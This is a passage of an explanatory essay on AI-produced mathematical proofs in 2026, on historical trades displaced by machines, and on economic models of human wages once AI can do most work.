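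OpenAI's researchers mostly decided where to put more effort, as the head of a laboratory does. They mention no mathematical idea that a person supplied during those 88 hours, although the agents could draw on decades of published work. Even this much steering may soon be unnecessary, since most of the 377 results in October came from a single prompt. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how much people steered the Hirsch proof.

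### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for most of a year. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, writes that their work builds on that of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That approach adds small, rapid ripples to a flow one after another, and the existing flow amplifies each ripple until it takes over. With a lot of AI help, Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They released the proof just before OpenAI's announcement, much earlier than planned.

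According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. He knew of almost nobody else trying to reach the prize problem through a smooth outside force, so he was suspicious when OpenAI said its proof used one. He had also put his drafts into Codex throughout the project and wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He said he did not know the answer and was not accusing anyone.

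OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that the rumour was about these two mathematicians. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. It offered to publish at the same time as them, and acknowledges that they were first to prove the Euler result with an outside force. On the drafts, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It also says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem.

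On either account, news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work set off OpenAI's effort. Such a rumour is valuable in itself, because a company can use it to decide where to direct its computing power. This does not show that OpenAI used their ideas, since a company that tries all four versions of a problem will try the ones with an outside force anyway. Only OpenAI has the training records that could settle the question about the drafts.

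Other researchers now have to decide whether it is safe to use AI companies' tools on unpublished work, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out. A mathematician who pays for the best tool may be helping a company that can put 10,000 agents on the same problem.

### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge seems to have contributed more to the Riemann proof than any person did to OpenAI's proof. In a note quoted by Mowshowitz, he says he had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching setting for the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him and produced tens of steps that left him in awe. His timeline covers less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge's employer benefits when Claude looks brilliant, but he had no obvious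 reason to play down his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

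Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. This mattered because a computer cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If somebody had defined "prime" so that no number qualified, any claim about all primes would have passed the computer's check.

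Dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the steps. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but very few can explain why.

### What mathematicians say about their work

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. People can read the Euler proof. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof exists only as code, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest, though mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about it. Tao had learned the ideas behind the September Euler proof from Buckmaster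 over the phone, which he described on the social network Mastodon as "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities" (Tao, 2026).

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it, and they have less reason to try once an answer exists. A proof itself would hardly change weather forecasting.

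Huiberts called the November results "the end of an era" and accepted the Hirsch disproof without reading it, because it had passed Lean's checks. The useful work left was explaining what it meant. An AI told Huiberts that the smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Practical versions of the simplex method also make small changes to the problem as they run, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that this can make the method efficient. People who solve linear programmes for a living can therefore mostly ignore the result.

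Gil Kalai ran two open online collaborations, in 2010 and 2015–16, in which mathematicians tried to settle two well-known problems, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the sunflower conjecture. OpenAI released solutions to both on the same day. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Kalai wrote that he was "especially happy" about the Hirsch result. Jesús De Loera, who told him the news, is planning an online seminar where experts will try to understand the new work on linear programming, instead of looking for a proof as they did in Kalai's collaborations.

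In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) wants the profession to rethink how it decides which questions and answers matter, with people at the centre of that decision. A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) predicted that people would look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them.

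### How secure the remaining roles are

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Grandmasters kept their jobs because audiences want to watch people compete. But hardly anyone pays to watch a person prove a theorem, so mathematicians need another reason for people to keep doing the work.

Current AI can already find the method for many major proofs. Alpöge's guidance is evidence that an expert can still help, but the October results suggest that this help is often unnecessary. The guidance consisted largely of comparing progress and reallocating effort, and Codex already did some of this, so it looks like work that people have not yet handed over. In chess, teams of humans and engines lost their advantage over engines alone within about twelve years, and mathematicians who guide AI may lose theirs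 sooner.

AI has also taken over much of the checking of proofs. On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a broader form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months going through it. According to Torres, within about eight hours of the posting, readers had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

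People still need to check that a formal statement matches what they meant. AI can draft the statement, but if the same system writes both the statement and the proof, nobody has tested whether it answered the right question. People will probably keep this job, even if a machine could do it, because they want to trust the answer. There is a backlog. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted in November that many of the October results had not yet gone through the full set of checks.

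In 2026, AI was worst at explaining proofs, as Alpöge's 250,000 pages show. This weakness may not last. In early September, Buckmaster and Alpöge were still reworking AI-generated arguments about the Euler equations into an acceptable form. By late November, they had a readable proof of a harder result, again with heavy AI help.

Choosing problems seems safer, because there is no correct answer as to which theorems are interesting. An AI could propose good problems, but people would still want a say in what they spend their time understanding. They would also have to do the understanding themselves, and many want to. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge on the Riemann proof, the audience packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. That enthusiasm is a good reason to expect people to keep doing mathematics,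 but it is not evidence of how many will be paid to do it.

Figures on jobs, doctoral places and journals can't yet show AI's effect, because universities mostly hire mathematicians and admit doctoral students once a year, and the biggest results came between September and November. Mathematicians with permanent posts have some protection, and most of them also teach. Doctoral students are more exposed, because they usually enter the profession by proving something new, and an AI might now solve a three-year thesis problem in an afternoon. The first sign of trouble may be fewer young people entering the field, as it was in English bootmaking.

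## What decided whether the work survived

The older cases are easier to judge than mathematics because they have run for longer. The table puts eight trades side by side.

| Trade | What the machine took | What people moved to | Who moved | How long it took | Numbers and pay | Was the new work automated later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature painters (Britain) | Small likenesses | Tinting photographs, running studios | Incumbents tinted; mostly newcomers ran studios | 20 to 30 years | Miniatures at the Royal Academy fell by over four-fifths; pay unknown | Yes, colour film ended most tinting |
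| Wood engravers | Copying pictures for the press | Touching up halftones, photography | Some incumbents | About 10 years at the big magazines | Few left after 1900; pay unknown | Yes, better screens ended most touching-up |
| Cinema musicians (US) | Accompanying films | Studio work, teaching, leaving music | The best incumbents got the studio jobs | Under 10 years | Theatre jobs fell from 22,000 to 4,100; studio pay was eight times higher | Partly, AI generates background music |
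| Telephone operators (US) | Connecting local calls | Secretarial and restaurant work | Mostly newcomers | One night in a town, 60 years nationally | Young operators in a town fell by 50–80%; displaced women moved to jobs paying about 5% less | Secretarial work declined after 1980 |
| Human computers (US) | Arithmetic | Programming, engineering | Some incumbents, share unknown | About 20 years | Occupation disappeared; later pay unknown | Partly, AI writes programs |
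| Bookkeeping clerks (US) | Adding up and recording accounts | Accountancy | Probably newcomers | 1983 to 2000 and continuing | Clerks −13%, accountants +44%; pay not compared | Not yet, judging by job numbers |
| Chess professionals | Finding the best move | Preparing with engines, playing for audiences, online teaching | Mostly incumbents | 10 to 20 years | More players than ever; very few earn well | Human-plus-machine teams lost their edge in about 12 years |
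| Mathematicians | Finding many proofs | Checking, explaining and choosing problems | Incumbents so far | Months | Too early to know | Partly, AI already checks proofs |

The evidence on pay has the most gaps. Feigenbaum and Gross followed ordinary telephone operators from job to job, but nobody seems to have done the same for engravers, cinema musicians or human computers.

In the trades that collapsed, the machine supplied everything most buyers were paying for. A magazine publisher paid an engraver for a picture that would print, and a halftone did that for a fraction of the price. Accountants did better because their clients also wanted somebody to decide what to forecast, which a spreadsheet could not do. Skill does not explain which trades survived. Wood engravers had served seven-year apprenticeships, and some cinema orchestras were nearly as large as symphony orchestras, but neither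 trade lasted long once a machine could do the job.

### How long the new work lasted

Several groups found work correcting a defect in the machine's output, and that work lasted only until somebody fixed the defect. Halftone screens improved quickly and soon left engravers little to touch up. Colour photography was a much harder problem, so studios were still paying people to tint portraits in the 1930s, long after the old miniaturists had died. Neither group could have known how long its work would last.

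Other people moved to a different industry, like the young women who became secretaries when the telephone exchange stopped hiring. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) lists stenographers, typists and secretaries among the occupations that added jobs rapidly between 1940 and 1980, then declined relative to others. A woman who learned to type at 18 in 1930 was 68 by 1980, so she could have spent her whole working life as a secretary before the decline began.

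The later automation of secretarial work does not mean that the first move into typing failed. It would have failed if typing had lasted only ten years, because the same women would have had to start again in middle age.

How long a technology takes to spread across a country is a poor guide to how much warning a worker gets. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operators' work with technology that dated from the 1880s. That delay did not help the operators who were still working on the day their exchange switched to automatic service.

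### Work wanted for its result and work wanted from a person

Callers wanted a connection, publishers wanted a printable picture and astronomers wanted a correct number. They cared who did the work only if that affected the result. Concert audiences, chess spectators and many buyers of paintings also care that a person did the work.

One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to ask whether buyers would mind learning afterwards that a machine did the job. A telephone caller would not, but someone who paid to watch a chess match would feel cheated on learning that both players were repeating an engine's moves, even though the chess would have been better.

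EIG's essay on the human touch describes a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy, although it looked exactly like the real thing. But the forger was also a person, so the owner wanted a Picasso, not just a painting made by a human. A painting by an unknown artist would have been no more welcome than the fake. This kind of preference protects famous artists much better than it protects other painters.

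The essay's other main example is the player piano, invented in 1895, which could play a tune from a roll of punched paper without a pianist. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, while player pianos have almost vanished, which is some evidence that guests like to have a person playing. However, player pianos lost out mainly to records and radio, which have also replaced the pianist in many hotels.

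Most occupations include some work where customers care who does it and some where they care only about the result. Chess players used to analyse unfinished games overnight as well as play, and the public let engines take over the analysis without complaint. Sargent's sitters wanted a portrait painted by him, while most people who bought a portrait in 1850 just wanted a likeness. It is therefore risky to call a whole occupation safe from automation because some of its customers care who does the work.

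We also risk arguing in a circle if we use the survival of the work as evidence that buyers wanted a person to do it. People at the time were bad at predicting which work buyers would want a person to do. The American musicians' union overestimated the demand for human performance when it expected audiences to tire of recorded music in cinemas. After Deep Blue, some people underestimated that demand and expected the public to lose interest in chess.

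Koenig's study of early American television avoids circular reasoning because it compared different kinds of live show, not just the ones that lasted. It found that television did less harm to immersive shows than to others, which fits the idea that live work is safer when being there is a large part of what people pay for.

### Miniature portraits and cinema orchestras

Miniatures were personal because of the sitter, and their owners usually had no special attachment to the painter. A man who carried a portrait of his wife wanted to see her face, and a photograph showed it at least as well, so the trade collapsed even though few objects were more personal.

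*Pictorialism and Late Victorian Photography*, a set of lecture notes, points out that photography gave families who could not afford a painting their first chance to own a likeness. These new customers explain why studios multiplied. Miniatures declined because people who could afford them chose photographs instead.

Today's buyers want a miniature because it is hard to paint, not for the likeness, which they could get free from a phone. Lester describes collectors who bring magnifying glasses to the annual exhibition to admire the detail, and says that many of the works cost only a few hundred pounds. A machine that made miniatures easy to paint would spoil them for these buyers. There are far fewer of them than there were people who wanted a small portrait in 1830.

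Cinema orchestras are harder to explain, because the musicians performed in person and much of the public sympathised with them. But nobody could buy the orchestra separately from the film, so the sympathy did not save their jobs. EIG's essay accepts that a lower price or better quality can outweigh the human touch, and gives cinema musicians and furniture as examples. Craft fairs still sell handmade furniture, but factories make the vast majority.

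When cinemas replaced live musicians with recorded soundtracks, audiences still heard human musicians, because an orchestra had played the score in a studio. This is good evidence that audiences will accept a recording of a human performance, but much weaker evidence about whether they will accept music that nobody played.

A preference for human work seems to protect jobs only when buyers will pay more for that work or accept a worse product. They can do that only if someone offers human work separately and they can tell it from the machine's version. A ticketed concert easily meets both conditions, but music in an advertisement meets neither, because the viewer didn't choose it and doesn't know who made it.

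### How far to trust these cases

People remember surviving trades better than vanished ones, as the neglect of hand spinning shows. Within a trade, they also better remember the workers whose careers continued. Human computers became famous largely through *Hidden Figures*, a 2016 book and film about women who went on to distinguished careers at NASA, but there is no film about the human computers in New York who were allowed only to add.

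Famous examples also get exaggerated. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024), a blog post about the research on operators, says that roughly one in every 13 working women, or nearly 8 per cent, was once a switchboard operator. But AT&T had about 350,000 operators at its peak in the late 1940s, when some 17 million American women had jobs, so the true share was probably closer to 2 per cent. People often tell the story to show that displaced workers find new jobs, the post notes, but this was least true of the older operators.

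Several of the trades also grew along with population and income, which can hide the damage a machine did. EIG's essay says that the United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. One reader commented that the population had grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, which would mean a little over half as many musicians per head as in 1900. The per-head figure is more useful to a young person judging the chances of a career in music.

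The essay similarly lists 67,500 travel agents whom online booking has not replaced. The country had well over 100,000 in 2000, so entering the occupation could have been a bad choice even though it survived.

Occupational labels also make it hard to tell whether work survived. Census headings change, as the British one for engravers did, and a label can stay the same while the job changes. For example, anyone who counted the artists of the Society of Wood Engravers together with the Victorian copyists would wrongly conclude that the trade had survived.

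A bigger limitation is that machines took over these trades one at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the share of working women exposed to dial telephones with the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. They acknowledge that software, robots and AI could affect a much wider range of jobs. A young woman who could not become a telephone operator in 1930 could look for other office jobs, nearly all of which people still did.

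### How economists count new kinds of job

Single cases cannot show how often new work appears across an economy. *New Frontiers*, by Autor and colleagues, estimates that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities added to the Census Bureau's index since 1940. The index has more than 30,000 job titles. When census clerks repeatedly find a job description that fits none of them, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add.

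The researchers compared successive editions and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already listed. The new titles include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018.

A new job title does not always mean a new activity. Restaurants had employed people to recommend wine long before 2010, when sommelier entered the index because enough people were doing the job. That growth still matters for employment, though the work was less novel than that of the first aircraft designers.

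The new work was also unevenly spread. By the same estimate, 74 per cent of professionals in 2018 were in new specialities, compared with 46 per cent of production workers. Between 1940 and 1980, many of the new titles were in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then they have been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced factory worker without a degree would have found many of the recent openings either out of reach or badly paid.

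The 60 per cent figure is probably too high because it comes from counting job titles, not workers. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) counted workers directly, using the job descriptions individuals had written on their forms. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three.

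If the older method overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the 60 per cent would fall to:

60 × 18.3 ÷ 33.3 ≈ 33 per cent

The error is likely to be smaller for older titles, which have had longer to attract workers, and the direct count's method of matching people to new titles is conservative by design. The true share of people working in jobs that hardly existed in 1940 is therefore probably between a third and 60 per cent.

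The direct count also shows that workers under 30 are the most likely to have a new kind of job and workers aged 55 to 64 the least. Better-educated people are more likely to have one even within the same occupation. The researchers traced some people from the 1940 census to the 1950 one. Of those who had established kinds of job in 1940, only 7.2 per cent were in new kinds ten years later, compared with 19 per cent of those who already had a new kind of job in 1940.

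These records do not identify which people had been displaced by machines, so they cannot show how those people fared. But like the evidence on telephone operators, they suggest that new work goes mainly to people who are starting out or have already shown they can adapt.

New kinds of work also pay best at first. Jobs with titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid similar workers nearly 5 per cent more than established jobs in the same occupation, industry and county. Jobs with titles from the 1970s paid slightly less than established ones. The recent jobs may simply be better, but the pattern is the same whether or not the jobs are linked to new technology. A likely explanation is that the skills are scarce at first and more people learn them later.

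### Technology that assists and technology that replaces

To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the wording of American patents with each occupation's job titles and official task descriptions. They counted a patent as assisting an occupation if it resembled the job titles, which mostly describe what workers produce, and as replacing workers if it resembled the descriptions of their tasks. They counted a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails as assisting nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine as replacing mail handlers. A patent could also count as both or neither.

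An occupation with 10 per cent more assisting patents gained new titles about 2 per cent faster over a decade. Replacing patents had no reliable effect on new titles. Having 10 per cent more assisting patents also raised an occupation's employment by about 0.4 per cent over a decade, while having 10 per cent more replacing patents lowered it by about the same amount.

Growing occupations might attract inventors, so the jobs could be causing the patents. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs twenty years earlier, and got similar results. Sorting inventions by their wording is still a rough method. Occupations with many assisting patents usually had many replacing ones too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

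Both technology and demand for what workers produce mattered. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports, while changes in the age of the population brought new titles in services such as nursing and food preparation. Autor and colleagues later found that American counties where the government paid for large factories during the Second World War had slightly more people in new kinds of jobs by 1950, though they had no such lead in 1940.

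The finding on replacing patents suggests that a single case, such as the growth in secretarial work after telephone exchanges switched to dialing, can make automation look too hopeful. However, the patent study would miss new work that appeared in a different occupation, which is what Feigenbaum and Gross think happened after the switch.

### Why the record cannot settle who gets future tasks

The index records new work better than lost work. Census staff rarely remove old titles, because somebody may use them again, so Autor and colleagues cannot count the kinds of job that died out. As with famous trades, the disappearances are the hardest part to see.

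The index also leaves out every new task that went straight to a machine. Its titles come from people describing their own jobs, so it records a task only if enough people do it for a living. When the web appeared in the 1990s, for example, sorting its pages so that users could find them became a new and enormously valuable task. Yahoo at first employed people to do this, but search engines soon did nearly all of it automatically, so it never became a common occupation.

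Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may well create new tasks for machines, which they cannot measure. Their figures therefore show how much work people found in new specialities, but not what share of all new tasks went to people. That share must have depended partly on what the machines of the time could do. Between 1940 and 2018 no machine could counsel a patient or design an aircraft by itself, so employers who wanted this work done had to hire people. The researchers leave open how AI will affect the balance between assisting workers and replacing them, and their data end four years before chatbots and image generators came into wide use.

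## Whether human work keeps its value when machines can do every task

In the earlier cases, displaced workers could move to other work because machines still could not do some tasks. The theory of trade between countries provides the best argument that people would still have work even if AI could do every paid task at least as well as any person.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose an hour of AI computing yields 10 reports or 2 lessons, and an hour of a person's time yields 1 report or 1 lesson. The AI is better at both, but each lesson takes it half an hour, in which it could have written 5 reports. The person gives up only 1 report to teach a lesson. Because this is less than the AI gives up, the person has a comparative advantage in teaching.

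If the person teaches a lesson, the AI can skip that lesson and write 5 more reports, whereas the person could write only 1 report instead. As long as people want more reports and lessons than the available computing can supply, leaving the person idle would be wasteful.

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. In his example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 worth of care in an appointment and a human doctor provides $200. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would gain $800 in care but lose $2,000 in engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith adds that a society made enormously rich by AI might readily pay $300 for a haircut.

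Comparative advantage tells the person which job to do, but the price of computing limits the pay. A school can get a lesson from the AI for half an hour of computing, so it has no reason to pay a person more than that. If computing costs $40 an hour, the most the person can earn is:

$40 × ½ = $20 an hour

If computing costs $0.50 an hour, teaching would pay the person at most 25 cents. The person should still teach, because writing reports would pay even less, but nobody could live on 25 cents at today's prices.

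Many readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replies that computing would still have an opportunity cost, because a richer society wants more from AI, and using AI for a less valuable task always means giving up a more valuable one.

The example partly supports him. If computing is the only cost of a report, a report costs $4 when computing is $40 an hour and 5 cents when it is $0.50 an hour. The teacher's hourly pay buys 5 reports either way, so it still buys as much of what AI produces. But it buys only one-eightieth as much of anything that has not become cheaper, such as housing in a crowded city. The argument therefore depends on computing staying scarce compared with the other things people need.

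Smith recognises this danger. AI needs computing power and people don't, but both need energy and land. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. He thinks chip-making has its own bottlenecks, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed much less. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he was describing a possibility, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres' use of land and energy.

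Restrepo gives another reason for doubt. In Smith's example, the AI should take over the appointments once the next piece of engineering is worth less than $800. If an economy kept adding engineering while leaving medicine to a fixed number of people, engineering would keep growing relative to medicine, and the economy would eventually do better to put computing into both. Restrepo points out that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods and sets their relative prices. The small country can still specialise, but it has to trade at those prices.

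Comparative advantage also does not determine how many jobs there will be. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a different optimist, adds that people could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages. Both replies are consistent with the theory of trade, but they show that the theory alone cannot establish Smith's prediction of "plentiful" or "high-paying" jobs.

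### Workers and horses

According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Wassily Leontief used horses in 1966 to illustrate what might happen to workers. Horses were still indispensable in 1910, after decades of rapid invention, but by 1960 their number in the United States had fallen by 85 per cent. On American farms, the number of horses and mules fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

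Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. If a farm brings in the same harvest with more tractors and fewer horses, the harvest per horse goes up, so the horses seem more productive even as the farmer gets rid of them. Rising output per worker is equally poor evidence that employers need workers more.

Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that between 1880 and 1920 farm draft animals ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested American cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5 per cent. A farmer with a tractor could use that land to grow food for sale. Feed from more than a quarter of the cropland was surely a large expense, though Smith thinks city land and the labour of looking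 after horses mattered more.

The same tractors displaced millions of farm workers. White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, says that the rapidly growing manufacturing and service sectors absorbed them. Unlike horses, farm workers could learn to work in a factory or a shop. General AI would remove much of that advantage, because machines could do that work too.

People would still differ from horses in other ways. They can own property, so a worker with shares in a computing company would gain from the machines that replaced her. They can vote to tax the owners of machines to support everyone else. They also buy things, and may prefer to buy some of them from other people. Employers do not decide how many people there are, whereas owners decided how many horses to breed.

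Property and votes would protect people's incomes but not the value of their work. A retired person can live comfortably on a pension without anyone wanting to hire them. The comparison with horses is therefore a reasonable warning about what employers might pay people, though it is a poor guide to how they would live. Leontief's warning was at least premature. American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, but that rise ended after the rate passed 10 per cent in 1982.

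### When too few tasks are left for people

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages might change as machines become able to do more tasks. They divide all work into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

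In this model, new jobs do not protect workers from automation. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, has a new job title, but the job combines older tasks such as reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do all of those tasks could do the new job too.

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 10 workers and 100 machines, where a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, there are 1.25 machines for each of those and only half a worker for each of the other 20. Workers are scarce, so they earn more than machines. If machines can do 95 tasks, there are two workers for each of the remaining 5. That is more than the economy needs, so some workers go back to tasks that machines can do, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

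The turning point comes at about 91 tasks. In Korinek and Suh's calculation with the same ratio of machines to workers, wages rise until machines can do roughly 83 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Wages can therefore fall sharply while some tasks still require a person.

Investment can prevent this, because more machines make workers scarce again. In the example, with 400 machines, workers would stay scarce until machines could do almost 98 of the tasks. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast machines are built, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four ways.

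| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They keep rising, with the economy growing about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
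| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a lowest wage of about 36 per cent of the initial one, so a collapse here does not mean that wages fall to zero. In the two AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since they depend on assumed values for saving and for how well one task can replace another.

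Land and minerals make the outcome worse for workers because nobody can produce more of them. When these earn a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Automating research has the opposite effect, since faster technical progress raises the value of all work, including people's. Korinek and Suh do not put both effects into one model, so they cannot tell which is larger.

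### How the labour share can approach zero while pay holds up

Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and scientific research are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

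In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work to themselves because the computing has more valuable uses. Either way, a worker's pay, like the teacher's in the earlier example, cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. Suppose that 1,000 such teachers each save half an hour of computing for every hour they work, so together they are worth 500 computers. If the economy also has 500 actual computers, and everything earns what it contributes, the labour share is:

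500 ÷ (500 + 500) = 50 per cent

If the number of computers grows to 49,500, it becomes:

500 ÷ (500 + 49,500) = 1 per cent

Each teacher still earns the equivalent of 5 reports an hour. The economy is now 50 times as large, and nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of computers. Labour's share of income can therefore approach zero without wages collapsing.

Restrepo compares computers with brains to show how far this could go. On his lowest estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so eight billion people perform 8 × 10^24. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10^22, so people still have about 800 times as much. But Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the human contribution negligible. Counting operations is a crude way to compare useful work, since a pocket calculator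 performs far fewer operations than a brain but is better at long division.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would never fall below their level before general AI. He argues that workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo measures from an earlier starting point, an economy with no computing where people do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages under full automation equal wages with no automation at all. They collapse from the higher level they reach in between, when machines do much of the work but people must still do the rest.

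Today's workers are in that middle position, so Restrepo's result does not guarantee their current pay. It also applies to workers as a group, so some could lose while others gain. He expects sudden wage cuts as machines learn the last tasks that need a particular skill, if computing is plentiful and only the abilities of AI limit automation. If computing is scarce, the change should be gradual. The separate zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, though Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

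Physical work could slow the fall in labour's share of income. Moving around and handling objects are easy for people but often take machines a great deal of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time and labour would keep a share of income. Labour would keep that share indefinitely only if machines could never do those tasks or if computing stopped growing.

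Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing the share again. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages also rise while the labour share falls if AI is a good but imperfect substitute for workers, because output grows faster than pay. If AI is a perfect substitute, wages fall, so the experience of the past forty years offers little reassurance about general AI.

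### How much work could depend on a preference for people

The one important exception in these models is work that buyers won't accept from a machine, however good its version is, because no amount of computing can then replace the worker. The economist Alex Imas expects such work to form a growing "relational sector", including teaching, nursing, hospitality and crafts. He argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend on things whose value depends partly on who provides them.

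Experiments support part of this. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone. In Imas's study of art prints, the premium for exclusivity was smaller when AI had made the work. But exclusivity differs from human involvement, since a company could also limit the supply of a machine-made product.

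Other experiments test human involvement more directly. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found in 2015 that labeling products as handmade made them more attractive to people, especially as gifts for loved ones. In 2023, Blaine Horton and colleagues found that people valued art less when told that AI had made it, even if they could not tell it from human work. These studies are good evidence that people care whether a human made something, but they don't show whether people would keep paying extra for it every week for years.

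Rich households' spending is the main evidence on how large the sector might become. Imas reports that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, with a much wider gap in spending on restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also cites research attributing more than 75 per cent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes.

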